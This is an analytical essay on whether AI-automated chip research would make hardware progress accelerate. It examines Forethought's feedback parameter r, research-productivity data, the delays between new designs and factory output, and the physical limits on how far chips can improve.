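Every base rate for chips comes from a period in which people did the research. If AI takes over that work, better chips will let companies run more AI researchers, and those researchers will design still better chips. This loop can speed up over time or fade out. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains what determines which happens. It is a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

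Their test depends on a number r, which is how many times performance per dollar doubles when research input doubles. They measure input cumulatively, as all the research done so far, because engineers build on everything that came before. If the total research input is R, performance is proportional to R^r. Once AI does the research, the amount of new research each year is proportional to performance, provided that spending on research chips stays constant. The growth rate of R then follows

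growth rate of R ∝ R^(r − 1)

If r is 1, research input keeps growing at a steady rate. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of input takes less time than the last, and if r is less than 1, each takes longer.

Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with small numbers. Suppose 200 units of past input yield 20 units of output a year, and a tenth of the output goes back into research. Input then grows by 2 units a year, or 1 percent. When input reaches 400, it needs 4 new units a year to keep growing at 1 percent. A tenth of output is just enough if output has doubled to 40, and input grows faster if output has more than doubled.

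For chips, they start with an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research yields about five doublings of performance per dollar. AI would replace only the thinking, which they assume makes up 60 percent of those inputs, so they reduce r to about 3. They then raise it to about 6 because better chips allow companies to train more capable models as well as run more copies of the old ones. They lower it to about 4 because progress gets harder, and lower it again, without giving a figure, because many experts think present chip technology is near its limits. They conclude that r is still "comfortably above 1" and put the probability that this loop alone would sustain accelerating progress at very roughly 65 percent.

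The 65 percent chance of acceleration is a judgement, and it applies only after AI has taken over all the cognitive work in chip research and only if regulation and other human obstacles do not interfere. Someone who gives even odds that AI will do all of this work by the early 2030s should therefore put the chance of acceleration within ten years closer to one in three.

### Is five doublings the right figure?

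The starting estimate of five for r is consistent with the 18-fold fall in research productivity. In Bloom and colleagues' data, chip density doubled 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so these data also give an r of about five.

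The value of r already includes falling productivity, so falling productivity alone is not an objection to the feedback argument. The same figures explain the historical rate of progress. Research effort doubled about every ten years, and with r at five, each doubling of effort brought five doublings of performance, which is about the 31-fold ten-year gain in the forecast.

The estimate credits research with all the progress, which is a weakness because growing output also made chips cheaper. If experience accounted for half of the fall in costs, as it roughly did in wartime production, r would be about 2.5 for all research inputs and 1.5 for the thinking alone. The second value is still above 1, but a modest further decline in r as chips approach their limits would end the acceleration.

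The value of r is more uncertain than the 60 percent adjustment suggests. Reducing r from 5 to 3 assumes that extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of laboratories, test wafers and machine time. If each advance requires a certain number of physical experiments, doubling the thinking without doubling the experiments might achieve very little, and r could fall below 1 soon after AI took over the research. Past data can't show which assumption is right because the industry has always expanded thinking and experiments together.

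AI researchers would also have to do a lot of work to change the trend, because progress depends on cumulative research input. If effort has grown 7 percent a year, all the chip research ever done amounts to about 14 years of work at the current level. Suppose AI did as much chip research as all human researchers combined for the last five years of the decade, while the humans kept working as before. Cumulative research input would then be about 30 percent higher by the end of the decade than it would have been without AI. Performance per dollar would be about 2.2 times as high as on the old trend if r is 3, and about 1.5 times as high if r is 1.5.

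Those gains are smaller than the ordinary error in a ten-year forecast. But if AI did ten times as much research as the human workforce over the same five years, total research input would be almost four times what it would otherwise be. With r at 3, performance per dollar would be about 60 times the trend level. So the effect depends heavily on how much research AI does and less on whether r is 3 or 4. However, production delays and physical limits would prevent a gain that large within five years.

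### How quickly could better designs reach buyers?

New software can spread as soon as developers have trained a model, which takes about three months according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Chip research takes longer to have an effect. Manufacturers need months to bring a new technique into their factories and many more months to produce a large stock of new chips, and building a new factory takes years. The delay is shortest for a new design from a company such as NVIDIA, because existing factories can often start making it at once. It is much longer for research at ASML, which supplies the machines that print circuits onto silicon, because the new machines must be built and installed before they can make any chips.

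The stock of existing chips slows the loop further. Recent sales have been large enough that another year at the same level would increase the world's computing capacity by 60 percent. If every chip sold that year were twice as good, the increase would be 120 percent, but total capacity would be only about 38 percent higher than with the old design. AI researchers who run on the whole stock would therefore get less than half the benefit of a new design in its first year.

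Forethought also expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes between specialists and never reaches an AI developer's training data. The tasks are also more varied, and researchers often have to make and test something physical before they know whether an idea works. Davidson and Hadshar note that even ordinary factories usually take one or two years to build, and that building them much faster would cost far more. They think AI could raise output before robots replace any workers, by directing people more effectively. That might shorten construction times, but it would not speed up reliability tests on new transistors.

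The chip industry's own plans show how easily physical work falls behind schedule. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* points out that the industry's roadmap once scheduled a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance between neighbouring lines in a chip's finest pattern) for 2028, but a later edition moved it to 2033. The essay compares this with the repeated delays to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the printing method used in the most advanced factories, which manufacturers postponed while cheaper alternatives still worked. Its author isn't sure whether the roadmap delay signals a plateau or reflects engineers finding easier improvements to make first, and reports that recent devices have shrunk faster than expected.

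Evidence from 2026 shows AI's growing use in software research more clearly than in chip research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. That measures how much the researchers use the agents rather than how much faster they work, and writing software involves few of the delays of making chips. Price data don't yet show whether agents are improving chip design. NVIDIA released its Blackwell chips in 2024, before today's agents existed, so agents designing chips can't have caused the rapid gain in performance per dollar in 2025.

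### How much could AI add before chips reach their limits?

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips could improve about 200-fold within today's technology and a million-fold or more in all. Ho and colleagues give a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold around their own estimate.

The larger figure comes from Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues assume that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, which leaves room for a gain of about 3 million times, or six and a half orders of magnitude. That assumption is favourable, and if each operation erased a thousand bits instead, the possible gain would be two orders of magnitude smaller.

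Both figures measure operations per joule, while the forecast is for operations per dollar. The two can diverge, since lower margins or cheaper factories would give buyers more computing for their money without saving energy, and a more efficient chip may cost so much to make that buyers gain little. The gap can't grow indefinitely, though, because someone has to supply and pay for the electricity.

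If energy efficiency keeps pace with performance per dollar, a 17-fold gain uses up four of the seven or eight doublings left in today's technology, and a 31-fold gain uses up five. AI research could multiply that gain by another 6 to 12 within ten years before chips reached the limit of today's technology. To add more, AI research would have to bring a different kind of device into mass production. Heat-assisted recording took 14 years to go from a laboratory demonstration to volume shipments, so for a new device to matter by 2036, AI would have to shorten that step considerably as well as speed up design.
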